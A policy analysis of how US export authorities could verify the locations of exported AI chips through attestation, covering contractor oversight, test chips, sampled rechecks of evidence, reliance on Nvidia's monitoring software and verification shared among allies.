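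Some of the CTBTO's success comes from how governments fund it. More than 180 countries have signed the treaty and share the cost. The United States pays a little over a fifth, so losing its contribution would strain the network but not close it immediately. Host institutions in about 90 countries run the stations, so no single contractor can stop the whole system. The arrangement has survived even though the treaty has never entered into force.

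A 2019 case resembles a chip that stops responding. On 8 August an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation. Two days later, the two nearest Russian stations that collect radioactive particles stopped sending data, and two more followed. Their operators told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. The first two stations were working again by 20 August, and other CTBTO stations had recorded the explosion. But outsiders couldn't prove whether the data had stopped because of a fault or a decision.

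### Which causes would carry over

| Cause | Where it happened | What it would do to chip attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Funding or authority to work ends on a fixed date | NVD, BIS licensing, website certificates; nearly CVE | Failed checks pile up and the chip registry goes out of date |
| Reliance on one contractor | NVD, CVE | One late signature can stop the service |
| Lost or untrained staff | NVD, BIS | Servers keep running but nobody can explain the failures |
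| Poor input data | NVD | Healthy chips fail because of wrong addresses or missing reference values |
| Work grows faster than staff | NVD | Investigators drop lower-priority cases |

Funding and contract problems are the most worrying causes of failure because they can stop a service even when its technology works. Their deadlines are also known in advance. NIST had 19 months to replace its contractor, every certificate shows its expiry date, and CISA could see when MITRE's contract would end. Commerce could guard against some of these problems in its own contracts, but someone would still have to act before the deadlines.

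A growing workload should be less of a problem for attestation than for the NVD. AI lets anyone with enough computing power find more software flaws, and each one adds to NIST's work without warning. Exporters can tell BIS how many chips they will ship next year, so the agency can hire ahead of the increase. The share of chips that fail is harder to predict, and a newly discovered flaw in a common chip model could multiply the number of cases in a day.

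These five cases can't show how often government services fail, because they were chosen for involving keys, analysts, contracts or remote sensors, and because failures are better documented than successes. An inspector general spent ten months examining the NVD's backlog, but nobody writes an equally detailed evaluation of a certificate authority's uneventful year. Four of the cases are American, and two of those concern the same flow of software flaws, so the problems they share may partly reflect US budgeting.

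The comparison is weakest where operators have to detect deception. The NVD's analysts study software flaws, which aren't attempts to deceive them, and an expired certificate is easy to detect. The monitoring network is a closer match, since its stations sign their data and a host government might want to conceal a test. But it has a few hundred stations at published locations, while an attestation service would have to cover millions of chips in private hands.

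A smuggler could also deliberately exploit weaknesses that caused only accidental harm in other services. If analysts worked through a backlog of 15,000 cases in order, they would not look into a chip that disappeared today until three months later. Government shutdowns are even easier to exploit, because Congress announces in advance when funding will run out.

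## Contracting the work out and keeping control of it

A private company can hire security engineers at market pay and, if its contract is already funded, may be able to keep working through a government shutdown. But the law reserves some tasks for federal employees, and Commerce has to determine which ones before it looks for a supplier for its location checks.

### What only federal employees may do

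US agencies may not use contractors for "inherently governmental functions". The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) defines these as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. They include using discretion when applying government authority, and carrying out the law in ways that significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons. Gathering information and giving advice are normally not included.

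The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) reserves some work for federal employees, such as conducting criminal investigations, deciding how regulations apply, and approving federal licensing actions and inspections. Contractors may generally provide inspection services and help to develop regulations, but either can become reserved work if officials leave too much to the contractor.

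The government is rewriting this regulation, so two versions are in use. Bradley (2025), Commerce's senior procurement executive, told the department's contracting officers in *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* to use the revised text from 15 January 2026. The revised text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps both lists of examples with small wording changes, and Bradley includes the 2011 policy letter among the requirements that still apply. The two versions should give the same answers for chip checks. In June the FAR Council (2026) asked for comments on a proposed rule covering this part of the regulation. The proposals gave no date for a final rule, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

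Neither version mentions chips, so Commerce's lawyers would have to apply the general tests. A plausible result looks like this:

| Task | What a contractor could do | What a federal official would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a verdict on a chip | Run the check and sign the result | Approve the rules for a pass and be able to overturn a result |
| Opening a case | Collect logs, phone the owner and recommend a next step | Decide whether to investigate, and conduct any criminal investigation |
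| Cancelling a permit | Carry out the order | Decide to cancel |
| Visiting a data centre | Inspect the machines and report | Approve the inspection |
| Distrusting a class of chips | Explain the flaw and mark the chips "unconfirmed" for an agreed period | Decide how to treat the class |

Verdicts are the easiest part of the work to delegate. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy lets contractors use some judgement if existing rules limit their choices and officials can review and override their decisions. Comparing a measurement with an approved list in software requires hardly any judgement.

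Cases are harder to contract out, and closing one matters as much as opening one. A contractor could close a case under a fixed rule if the owner updates a driver and the chip then passes. But if the contractor also dismissed slow replies as network trouble, and no official reviewed them, it would in effect be choosing whom BIS investigates. The policy letter bars contractors from work that leaves officials with no real decision to make.

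Cancelling a permit stops somebody's computer, so an official should make that decision. The safer arrangement is for the contractor to keep renewing permits until an official orders it to stop. BIS could instead have the contractor apply a rule, such as refusing a chip a new permit after ten failed checks. That might formally satisfy the policy letter, but with one-day permits, a chip that failed its tenth check on Friday night would stop before anyone at BIS had seen the file. The policy letter tells agencies to consider whether time pressure will limit their control, and to keep the work in government if it will.

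An agency must also determine in writing that a contract includes no inherently governmental functions, and again whenever it changes the statement of work. If Commerce hired a company to flag chips and later wanted the company to manage permits, Commerce would need a new determination.

Subpart 7.5 covers only the government's own service contracts. It wouldn't apply directly if exporters hired and paid the BIS-accredited auditors that Avellar and Grunewald suggest. BIS would then have to control the auditors through the conditions of their accreditation, and no accreditation system exists yet.

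### Four kinds of supplier

In the running example, the technical work takes ten specialists and a five-person desk. The costs in the table are based on $500,000 a year per person at a research centre and $400,000 at a contractor, including overheads, and on the assumption that a company with an existing product can spread half its staff costs over other customers. All these figures, and the times, are rough guesses.

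| Supplier | Skills | Time to a working trial | Yearly cost, excluding landmarks | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centre | Strong on cryptography and testing, less used to running a public service | 6 to 9 months | $7.5 million | Few commercial conflicts, but it depends on government sponsors |
| Defence or cloud contractor | Strong on servers and round-the-clock work | 9 to 15 months | $6 million | Cloud companies own many of the chips |
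| Location-verification company | Strong on detecting disguised locations, with little record on AI chips | 3 to 6 months | $3 million | It may sell to the exporters it checks |
| Independent attestation provider, such as Intel | Strong on attestation, but would need landmark servers | 3 to 6 months | $3 million | It may compete with the chipmaker |

Federally funded research centres are private organisations that work for government sponsors under long-term agreements. They can see sensitive government data but are not supposed to use that access to compete with ordinary companies. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE operates, so Commerce would have an agreement to start from. Such a centre would be good at designing the service and trying to break it, but round-the-clock user support, such as answering calls about old drivers, would be a poor use of its engineers.

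A large cloud company could put landmark servers in dozens of countries within weeks. But it would be checking its own data centres along with those of its competitors, and some cloud companies also design AI chips. A defence contractor would have fewer conflicts of interest, though it would probably rent the landmarks from a cloud company. Competitive bidding is also slow. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and Commerce would have only a year to issue its rule and put it into effect.

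Intel's attestation service can check a chip independently of the company that owns the data centre, but it is less independent of the chip industry and the US government. Intel competes with Nvidia in selling AI chips. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, and the following month Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in it. A data centre owner in Malaysia who disputed a result would cite these interests as reasons to doubt it, though they don't mean that Intel would falsify one.

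Commerce can't rely on standard contract language to deal with these conflicts. Bradley notes that the revised text doesn't implement a pending rule on organisational conflicts of interest. Commerce should therefore write its own clause forbidding suppliers to check chips that belong to them, their parent companies or their customers. It should also bar any company that helps to draft the chip security rule from bidding to run the checks.

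All four suppliers would depend on the chipmaker for device certificates, reference values and revocation data. Even a location company, which mostly measures time, would need this data, because a fast reply is useful only if someone confirms that the right chip signed it. The agency should make the agreement for access to the data directly with the chipmaker. If the contractor held the agreement, replacing the contractor could cut off the data.

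Under the revised regulation, agencies must buy commercial products and services whenever feasible, which favours the last two suppliers in the table. That seems right for a trial. A commercial company could run the checks and a research centre could test them, which would add perhaps a few million dollars but avoid having the operator assess its own work.

### GeoComply's offer

GeoComply, best known for checking that online gamblers are somewhere betting is legal, already markets location checks for AI chips. It made the case for them in February 2026 with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a network of "Ground Truth" servers, its name for landmark servers, which trusted organisations would control from friendly countries. The servers would check the chips' locations and one another's.

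This is much the same design as the one IAPS outlined, so the method is credible. But the report gives no error rates, price or number of servers, and some of its claims are too confident. It calls the chip's private key "unextractable" and says it would be physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is, which leaves out the risk of stolen keys.

GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls*, a sales page, claims more than 15 years of work for highly regulated industries. According to the February report, the company's technology is on more than 200 million devices, 40 times the number of chips in the example. But most of those devices are presumably phones and computers, which can supply satellite positions or the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, and GeoComply says that AI chips need a different approach. Its record is good evidence that it can run a large service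 and deal with people who lie about where they are, but weaker evidence that it can locate a server rack by timing alone.

GeoComply's main precedent is financial sanctions. The Treasury Department recommends that companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places, and US authorities have fined financial institutions that served them. This outsources the work without a government contract, since the regulated company buys the technology and pays the fine if it fails. The approach works best against large companies with something to lose, because a new reseller set up to smuggle chips to China has little reason to buy an accurate service.

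The company would profit from the law it asks Congress to pass, as would the other tracking companies that back the bill. It sells location checks to exporters' compliance teams, and its sales page links to the February report. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes the bill, but the Semiconductor Industry Association also has a financial interest, because its members would bear much of the cost of adding the mechanisms. A trial with published error rates would be more useful than either side's assurances.

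GeoComply also shows why an agency has to set the rules itself. On its sales page, the company promises that customers can configure risk thresholds and how alarms are escalated. That is normal for commercial software, but if an exporter could choose the threshold, a chip that BIS would want to investigate might never raise an alarm.

### Checking the contractor's work

Commerce needs access to the raw evidence behind each verdict: the random number sent to the chip, its signed report, the certificates, the revocation replies and the times recorded by each landmark. If that comes to 20 kilobytes per check, daily checks of five million chips produce 100 gigabytes a day, or about 37 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

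The agency could then rerun the checks with its own copy of the verifier. It could recheck every signature, since a day's worth would need only about half a processor core. Foreign owners may object to the US government holding their firmware versions, so the evidence could stay with the contractor. The agency's software would run there and send back only the results, and officials would ask for a full report when a case required one.

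Rechecking signatures won't reveal false timings, because the contractor runs the landmarks that record them. GeoComply proposes that landmarks check one another, which helps against an outsider who compromises one of them but not against an operator who controls them all. The agency needs a few landmarks that the contractor doesn't run, so that it can re-time a random sample of chips.

But the agency can learn little about missed smuggling from even a fairly large random sample, because misplaced chips are rare. Suppose one chip in 1,000 is in the wrong place and the contractor misses 5 percent of those. Then only one result in 20,000 is a wrong pass, and the agency would have to recheck about 60,000 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding a wrong pass.

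### Test chips

Test chips solve this problem by giving the contractor many misplaced chips to find. The agency picks chips whose true location it knows and gives the contractor a registry entry that names somewhere else. If the contractor misses a share *m* of misplaced chips, and the agency uses *n* independent test chips, then:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

With *m* = 0.05 and *n* = 60, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. A better contractor takes more chips to catch out:

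| Share of misplaced chips missed | Test chips for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The agency shouldn't end the contract over one miss, because even a contractor that misses only 1 percent has a 45 percent chance of at least one miss in 60 tests. The agency could instead run three rounds of 60 tests, 180 in all, and impose a penalty for five or more misses. That would catch a contractor that misses 5 percent about 95 percent of the time, and would wrongly penalise the 1 percent contractor about 4 percent of the time.

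These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Sixty chips in one building amount to little more than one test, since a bad landmark nearby would affect them all. The chips should be in different countries, on different networks and of different models, and the agency should change the locations between rounds. Some should be near borders. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that members of an expert working group expect early systems to locate chips only to within a few hundred miles of a landmark. A contractor could easily notice that a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur is in Ohio and still miss a chip that is just across the border from where it is registered.

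The contractor mustn't be able to recognise the test chips. They need ordinary-looking owners and histories, and their network addresses shouldn't reveal their true location, because a smuggler would disguise the addresses too. Renting 60 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.05 million. The agency wouldn't have to move the chips, since it could change their addresses in the registry instead.

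Some test chips also have to imitate the ways smugglers evade detection. A chip that replies normally from the wrong place tests the contractor's ordinary accuracy, but a smuggler may use a private optical line or answer with a stolen key. A contractor that finds all 60 chips that reply normally, but none that use these methods, would catch only careless smugglers. With the chipmaker's help, the agency could simulate a stolen key by putting a second copy of a test chip's key on a machine near the approved location.

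The agency should measure false alarms as well, because a contractor could avoid misses by flagging every chip. If a cautious contractor doubled the rate of unexplained failures from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a month, the scheme would need another 71 analysts, at about $14 million a year. Tang and Tran describe location checks as a way to decide where to look first, but the checks don't help with that if they flag more chips than analysts can investigate. The contract therefore has to limit both misses and false alarms.

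### Outages, handover and a second supplier

US contract law generally doesn't enforce pure penalties, so contracts usually reduce the contractor's fee when the service is down. For a flagging system with daily checks, the contract could allow 8.8 hours of downtime a year and cut the monthly fee by, say, 3 percent for each further day on which chips went unchecked. These cuts give the contractor a reason to hide outages, for example by repeating the previous day's passes when its landmarks fail. The contract should require the contractor to report unchecked chips as "not checked" and treat an invented pass as grounds for ending the contract.

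The contractor will sometimes blame the chipmaker for failures, sometimes correctly. Commerce could excuse the contractor for outages at Nvidia's servers but still require it to keep copies of reference values, so that a short outage doesn't stop the checks.

It is easiest for the agency to arrange a future handover to a new supplier before it awards the contract. The agency should own the chip registry, the logs and the domain names that data centres use to reach the verifier. If it owns those names, it can redirect software in, say, 5,000 data centres to a new supplier's verifier with one change, and the supplier doesn't have to ask every owner to change a setting. The agency should also control the verifier's signing keys, or at least be able to replace them without the contractor's help.

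Software is more difficult, because a company that developed its product with its own money will rarely give away the source code. Commerce could ask the company to deposit a copy with a third party, which would release it if the company failed or quit the contract. Commerce could also require published formats for evidence and verdicts, so that another company's software can read the old records. The second condition is probably more useful, since a new team may need months to understand someone else's code.

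A second supplier makes all of these terms easier to enforce. It could check a random 10 percent of the chips every day while the main contractor checks them all. If the second supplier finds 180 misplaced chips in that sample and the main contractor has found 171 of them, the main contractor has missed about 5 percent of the misplaced chips. This estimate will be too low if the same trick fools both companies. A stolen key could well do that, because both would rely on the same data from the chipmaker.

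Keeping a second supplier ready would cost perhaps $1 million to $2 million a year if that supplier already has other customers. Commerce could then move the remaining 90 percent of the chips to it in weeks. NIST had no second supplier to switch to when its vulnerability database contract lapsed in 2024.

### The team that has to stay

The agency still needs people who can specify the service, test it and replace the supplier. About eight would be a reasonable minimum:

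| Role | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official and deputy | 2 | Set the rules for a pass and decide when to distrust a class of chips |
| Verifier engineers | 2 | Run the agency's own copy of the verifier and recheck evidence |
| Hardware-security specialists | 2 | Judge new flaws, question the chipmaker and design cheating tests |
| Network engineer | 1 | Manage test chips and the agency's own landmarks |
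| Contract manager | 1 | Track performance, payments and deadlines |

Six of the eight people are the emergency team from the earlier example, whom the agency would need under any arrangement. At roughly $308,000 per position, the rate in BIS's 2027 request for engineers, all eight would cost about $2.5 million a year. They would share lawyers and contracting officers with the rest of Commerce.

Outsourcing the casework would save far more federal posts. If contractors did the analysts' work and closed 90 percent of the 5,000 monthly cases under fixed rules, officials would have to decide the other 500. That would take 6,000 hours a year at an hour per case, and reviewing one in 20 of the closed cases for 20 minutes each would add another 900. Four officials could do this work. With 28 visiting officers, the scheme would need 40 federal employees instead of 114. It wouldn't necessarily be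 cheaper, because the contractor has to pay its analysts. But a contractor could probably hire 50 more analysts in a busy month, which BIS could not do.

Contractors could also make the visits in principle, since the regulation generally permits contracted inspections. But host governments may insist on dealing with US officials, and a reseller in Bangkok may not admit anyone else.

Eight people could keep a flagging service going in office hours for a few weeks while a new supplier took over, provided they had practised, but they couldn't staff a desk day and night. Commerce could have them run the service alone for one week each year, so that any problems show up before a contractor goes bankrupt and they have to take over.

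### Whether outsourcing would hollow out the agency

Critics of outsourcing argue that such a team doesn't last. The contractor pays more and has the interesting work, so good engineers leave the agency for it. Those who stay read reports about a system they no longer know how to run. After five years the agency asks the contractor to help write the specification for the next contract, which the regulation generally allows, and the contractor writes one that describes its own product. The Congressional Research Service's *Sourcing Policy* describes the broader concern that overreliance on contractors can weaken an agency's control over its mission.

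Many people share that worry. When the Office of Federal Procurement Policy published a draft policy letter in 2010, about 30,000 people sent a form letter asking it to reserve much more work for federal employees. Around 240 sent a different form letter warning that the policy would discourage agencies from using contractors well. The office kept its narrower definition of the work to be reserved. It replied that relying on contractors isn't a problem in itself, and that an agency can often fix overreliance by assigning more people to manage its contracts.

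For chip checks, that reply is fairly persuasive. BIS has no attestation team to lose, and if it didn't use a contractor, it would realistically go several years without location checks. The eight people would also have technical work of their own, because somebody has to run the second verifier, place the test chips and think of new ways to cheat. Engineers may find that work more attractive than keeping servers online.

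That reply holds only if the team exists, though. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy requires enough trained federal staff to judge a contractor's work independently for as long as the contract runs. On a team of eight, three resignations could leave BIS unable to meet that requirement, and BIS has lost semiconductor experts recently enough that it can't rule them out. It should therefore hire at least the two verifier engineers and one hardware specialist before it asks for bids. If it signs a contract first, the contractor will decide how the system works, and the new staff will learn about it from the company they are supposed to check.

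## Who verifies in practice when government capacity is short

If Commerce hires no engineers and signs no contract, Nvidia will still be checking exported chips, as it already does. The law could still name BIS as the verifier, but BIS would know only what Nvidia passes on if Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values, runs the servers and stores the raw results.

Suppose 1,000 chips in a Johor data centre stop responding to attestation checks. Nvidia's support staff phone the owner, who blames a new firewall, and they record a network fault. At the end of the month, Nvidia tells BIS that 99.9 percent of chips passed and that it knows of no diversion. Nvidia may believe all of that, but if the chips are actually in Shenzhen, BIS won't hear about it because a support engineer accepted the owner's explanation.

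Four questions help to identify the real verifier, meaning the party that decides what the regulator learns:

1. Who sees a failed check first? That party can repeat the check, phone the owner or do nothing before anyone else knows.
2. Who can excuse it? Most failures have innocent causes, so somebody has to close thousands of cases, and a wrongly closed case looks like all the others.
3. Who can recompute the verdict? This takes the signed report, the certificates, the reference values and the times that the landmark servers recorded. A spreadsheet of passes and fails isn't enough.
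4. Who can keep the service running if the other party leaves?

Congress is already arguing about who knew what in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says Nvidia didn't know. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator wants the letters that would show what Commerce had told Nvidia. Such disputes would be easier to settle if every failed check were reported to Nvidia and BIS on the same day.

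### What Nvidia's software collects, and who sees it

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data on temperatures, power use, errors and workloads to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. The agent can't change a chip's settings, and its source code is open, so customers can see what it collects.

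The software also runs attestation checks, daily or on demand. According to Nvidia, the agent sends each chip's signed measurements to the company's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The customer can then download a report. The dashboard also lists H100s, which this attestation doesn't cover, so no signature backs up those entries.

According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, Nvidia's software measures delays between a customer's chips and Nvidia's own servers to infer the chips' location about as accurately as other internet-based services do. Nvidia's servers act as landmark servers, so a regulator relying on the result would have to trust Nvidia's clocks and its records of where those servers are.

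On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds as part of a wider compliance programme. These companies can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor*. BIS therefore seems to rely on the customer to show its auditors a result that Nvidia computed. Nvidia doesn't appear to have offered BIS a direct feed of failed checks or the signed evidence behind them.

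Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to confirm that products are still there, Martin reports. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join the monitoring to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An executive at a reseller in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt the software if that helped customers get approved for chips. Nvidia can threaten to withhold partner status without proving anything in court, and that threat could work faster than a BIS fine.

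In practice, Nvidia is the verifier for the chips it monitors. Nvidia and the customer see failures first, and Nvidia can accept the customer's explanation. It can also recompute any verdict. Its monitoring service would continue even if the Bureau of Industry and Security lost interest, because customers use it to find overheating chips and bad drivers.

### What Nvidia says about feasibility

Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements feasible. He said that in conversations about technical safeguards, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises the interview, notes that the account comes from one lawmaker, that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that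 the company didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

The account is plausible. Foster worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips before entering Congress. In an earlier Reuters article, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

In public Nvidia has been more guarded. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia didn't answer directly but said governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of its products. It had confirmed to Reuters the previous December that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. The CAIS Action Fund,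 which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", so Foster's account may be less new than it sounds.

The November announcement is strong evidence that Nvidia can locate a cooperating customer's chips, since the company now markets Fleet Intelligence for that purpose. The announcement leaves open how well the software would work if the owner were cheating, and what BIS would get to see.

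### Three ways to divide the checking

The running example of five million chips gives a rough idea of what BIS would need under three arrangements. Each includes the 28 officers who make 600 visits a year.

| | BIS gets company reports | BIS rechecks a sample | A government service checks every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal staff | 32 | 40 | 114 |
| Errors it can catch | Gaps between export records and reports | Also invented passes and miscalculated verdicts | Also false timings and unreported failures |
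| What it takes on trust from the chipmaker | Nearly everything | Timings, keys, reference values and firmware | Keys, reference values and firmware |

#### Company reports only

Suppose the chipmaker closes the easiest 90 percent of the 5,000 unexplained failures each month and sends BIS the other 500 with its findings. If an official spends an hour on each, BIS needs four officials as well as the visiting officers. BIS would need about 60 analysts to investigate those 500 itself, so most of the saving comes from accepting the company's investigations.

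This arrangement can still catch some large frauds. If export records show that an owner received 40,000 chips and the company's report covers 31,000, an official can ask about the other 9,000. But the official can't discover that someone made up a passing result or that customer support excused a failure it shouldn't have. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS already relies partly on industry tips and voluntary disclosures to find diversion. Company reports would mostly give it more of the same kind of information, and the pending bill doesn't require Commerce to demand these reports.

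Nvidia's changing statements about chip smuggling are a reason not to rely on its word alone. In 2025 CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Several of his other answers at the hearing also appeared to contradict his earlier comments, according to PBS News' *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments* (2026).

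Huang may simply have learned more, and he maintains that Nvidia complied with export controls. But a regulator that relied on the company's word in 2025 would have seen little reason to investigate, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers were moving hundreds of thousands of chips at the time.

Nvidia's staff would also face a conflict of interest. Megaspeed had $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, according to internal documents that Reuters examined. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) repeats the figure but notes that the documents don't prove that any of the equipment reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An employee deciding whether to report a customer of that size would know that Nvidia might lose a lot of revenue. Nvidia's new compliance chief will report to the board as well as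 to Huang, which should help, but the company that sells the chips would still make the decision.

#### Rechecking a sample

Here the chipmaker keeps running the service but gives BIS some of the raw evidence. BIS adds the eight-person team it would need to oversee a contractor, for a total of 40 people. The work could go like this:

1. Each morning BIS sends the company a random value. The company's servers mix it into every nonce that day, together with a fresh random number of their own. A chip can't have signed its reply before that morning, and nobody can predict the nonce and prepare a fast answer near a landmark.
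2. In the evening the company sends BIS a fingerprint of all the day's evidence, computed so that any later change to the evidence would produce a different fingerprint.
3. BIS then picks 50,000 chips, 1 percent of the total, at random from its own chip registry. The company hands over the evidence for those chips, including any failures.
4. BIS's copy of the verifier recomputes the verdicts and lists every difference.

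At 20 kilobytes per check, the sample comes to one gigabyte a day. With ten signatures per check, one processor core verifying 1,000 signatures a second would finish a day's sample in just over eight minutes. BIS could recheck everything, but using a sample would keep the government from receiving most foreign data centres' firmware versions.

A sample this size quickly exposes large-scale fraud. If the company faked passes for 500 missing chips, BIS would have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one of them on the first day. For a single missing eight-chip server, the chance is about 8 percent a day and 91 percent over 30 days. BIS has to draw the sample from its own registry, though, because a sample drawn from the company's list would never include chips the company left off.

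The recheck can't show that the recorded times are true. If Nvidia's landmark recorded 5 ms when the reply took 25 ms, all the signatures would still be valid. To catch this, the team would need a few landmarks of its own to re-time some chips. The recheck would also miss a stolen device key, because BIS would be repeating the same calculation on the same misleading evidence.

#### A government service for every chip

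Under this arrangement, a government service sends the challenges, times the replies and sees failures before the chipmaker does. It needs all 114 people in the example, plus landmarks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the "trusted server network" the bill assumes doesn't exist yet, and puts the cost at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers. Transformer notes that a demonstration with H100 chips ran on ordinary Google cloud servers, which would be cheaper but require trusting Google.

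Even this service would depend on the chipmaker. If Nvidia stopped supplying reference values and a tenth of the chips got a new driver each week, then after four weeks the government would be unable to judge the software on about a third of them. It also couldn't tell from outside whether new firmware reported its measurements accurately.

A government service would also have trouble interpreting missing replies. Many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no internet connection, and CSIS says that the largest cloud companies rarely run all the chips they have bought at once. If 2,000 chips stopped replying, the government service would not see why, whereas Nvidia might already know that the customer had switched them off for maintenance, because Nvidia engineers had helped to plan the work.

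Foster plans to go further with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Software would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The government could hold the key that signs the licences, but the chipmaker would have to write the firmware that enforces the requirement, so the government would still be trusting the chipmaker to implement it correctly.

### Whether chipmakers get the job by default

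The argument that a weak agency must leave verification to chipmakers is partly right. Nvidia holds the signing keys for new certificates, writes the firmware, approves the reference values and has contacts in each data centre. BIS couldn't replicate any of this by hiring ten good engineers. Nvidia will also always have more people working on these chips than a regulator does, because it needs most of these capabilities for its ordinary business.

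A regulator can check a chipmaker's work without matching its capacity. Checking a signature takes about a thousandth of a second, and copying evidence takes almost no resources. The sampling arrangement needs only eight more people than the arrangement where BIS reads company reports. Two of the eight, the verifier engineers, could do most of the daily rechecking.

BIS can also use export licences to get the evidence. Exporters now need its permission to ship advanced chips to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants. It could make access to signed evidence one of those conditions without waiting for the Chip Security Act. Nvidia could refuse, but it would lose sales. Nvidia and BIS therefore depend on each other, even though BIS has far fewer engineers.

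Physical checks don't depend on the chipmaker's cryptography. If an officer opens a server and finds a dummy inside, that finding stands whatever Nvidia's verdict. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they suspected would be diverted to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They did this only in selected investigations, and a smuggler who unpacks the servers may find the tracker. Still, if a tracker turns up in Shenzhen while Fleet Intelligence places the same chips in Singapore, BIS has good reason to question Nvidia's other results.

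CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends taking the measurements away from the chipmaker as well, and having a trusted third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would address the false timings that a sample of signatures can't reveal. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and for checking that it is there. It lists BIS, chip designers and third parties as candidates. If BIS gave that responsibility to the chip designers, they would decide which moves were authorised, and an independent server operator would be comparing its measurements with the designers' own list.

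Weak capacity makes it very likely that chipmakers will run the first check, at least for several years, but BIS doesn't have to accept the results without checking them. Whether it does will depend mostly on whether Commerce asks for the raw evidence at the start, while Nvidia is anxious to show Congress that it is cooperating, and on whether BIS has anyone who can interpret that evidence. If the first rule requires only a monthly summary, companies will build systems that produce only that, and they will reasonably object to the cost when BIS asks for more.

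### Sharing a service among allies

Several governments could run a verifier together. If five of them lent two engineers each, they would fill the ten specialist posts without any one agency recruiting a whole team. Offices in Washington, London and Tokyo could take turns staffing the verifier during their own working days, so few people would have to work nights. Each government could also rerun the checks on the same evidence, and a difference between two results would reveal a bug or a false entry.

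Foreign owners might also find a shared service easier to accept. The members could divide control of the verifier's signing key so that three governments had to act together to restore or replace it. A Frankfurt bank that distrusts the NSA might accept the service if German officials had helped write its rules and could inspect its software.

Pooling would do less for investigations, which take 99 of the 114 people. CSIS recommends data-sharing agreements and joint investigations with authorities in places where diversion is common, and names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Other governments are more likely to lend cryptographers, but Malaysian officials could be more useful to BIS than another team of engineers in London because they can enter a warehouse in Johor under their own law. Hong Kong's authorities answer to Beijing and have little reason to help enforce controls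 aimed at China.

The members would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. A transfer that breaks American rules may be legal under Japanese or Malaysian ones, and a government might hesitate to report a large employer at home. BIS would need permission to share approved locations, and some members would want to see the licence files behind them. Negotiating this could easily take longer than the year the pending bill allows for a final rule. Every member would still depend on the same chipmaker for device certificates and reference values. However, five governments asking the chipmaker together to explain an unexpected measurement would probably get an answer sooner than BIS would alone.

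BIS could start smaller by lending an ally a copy of its verifier and a few hundred test reports, and asking a partner agency in Malaysia to visit ten sites where chips had failed attestation. The visits would show whether local inspectors can gain access to sites faster than an American officer can, and whether they report what they find.
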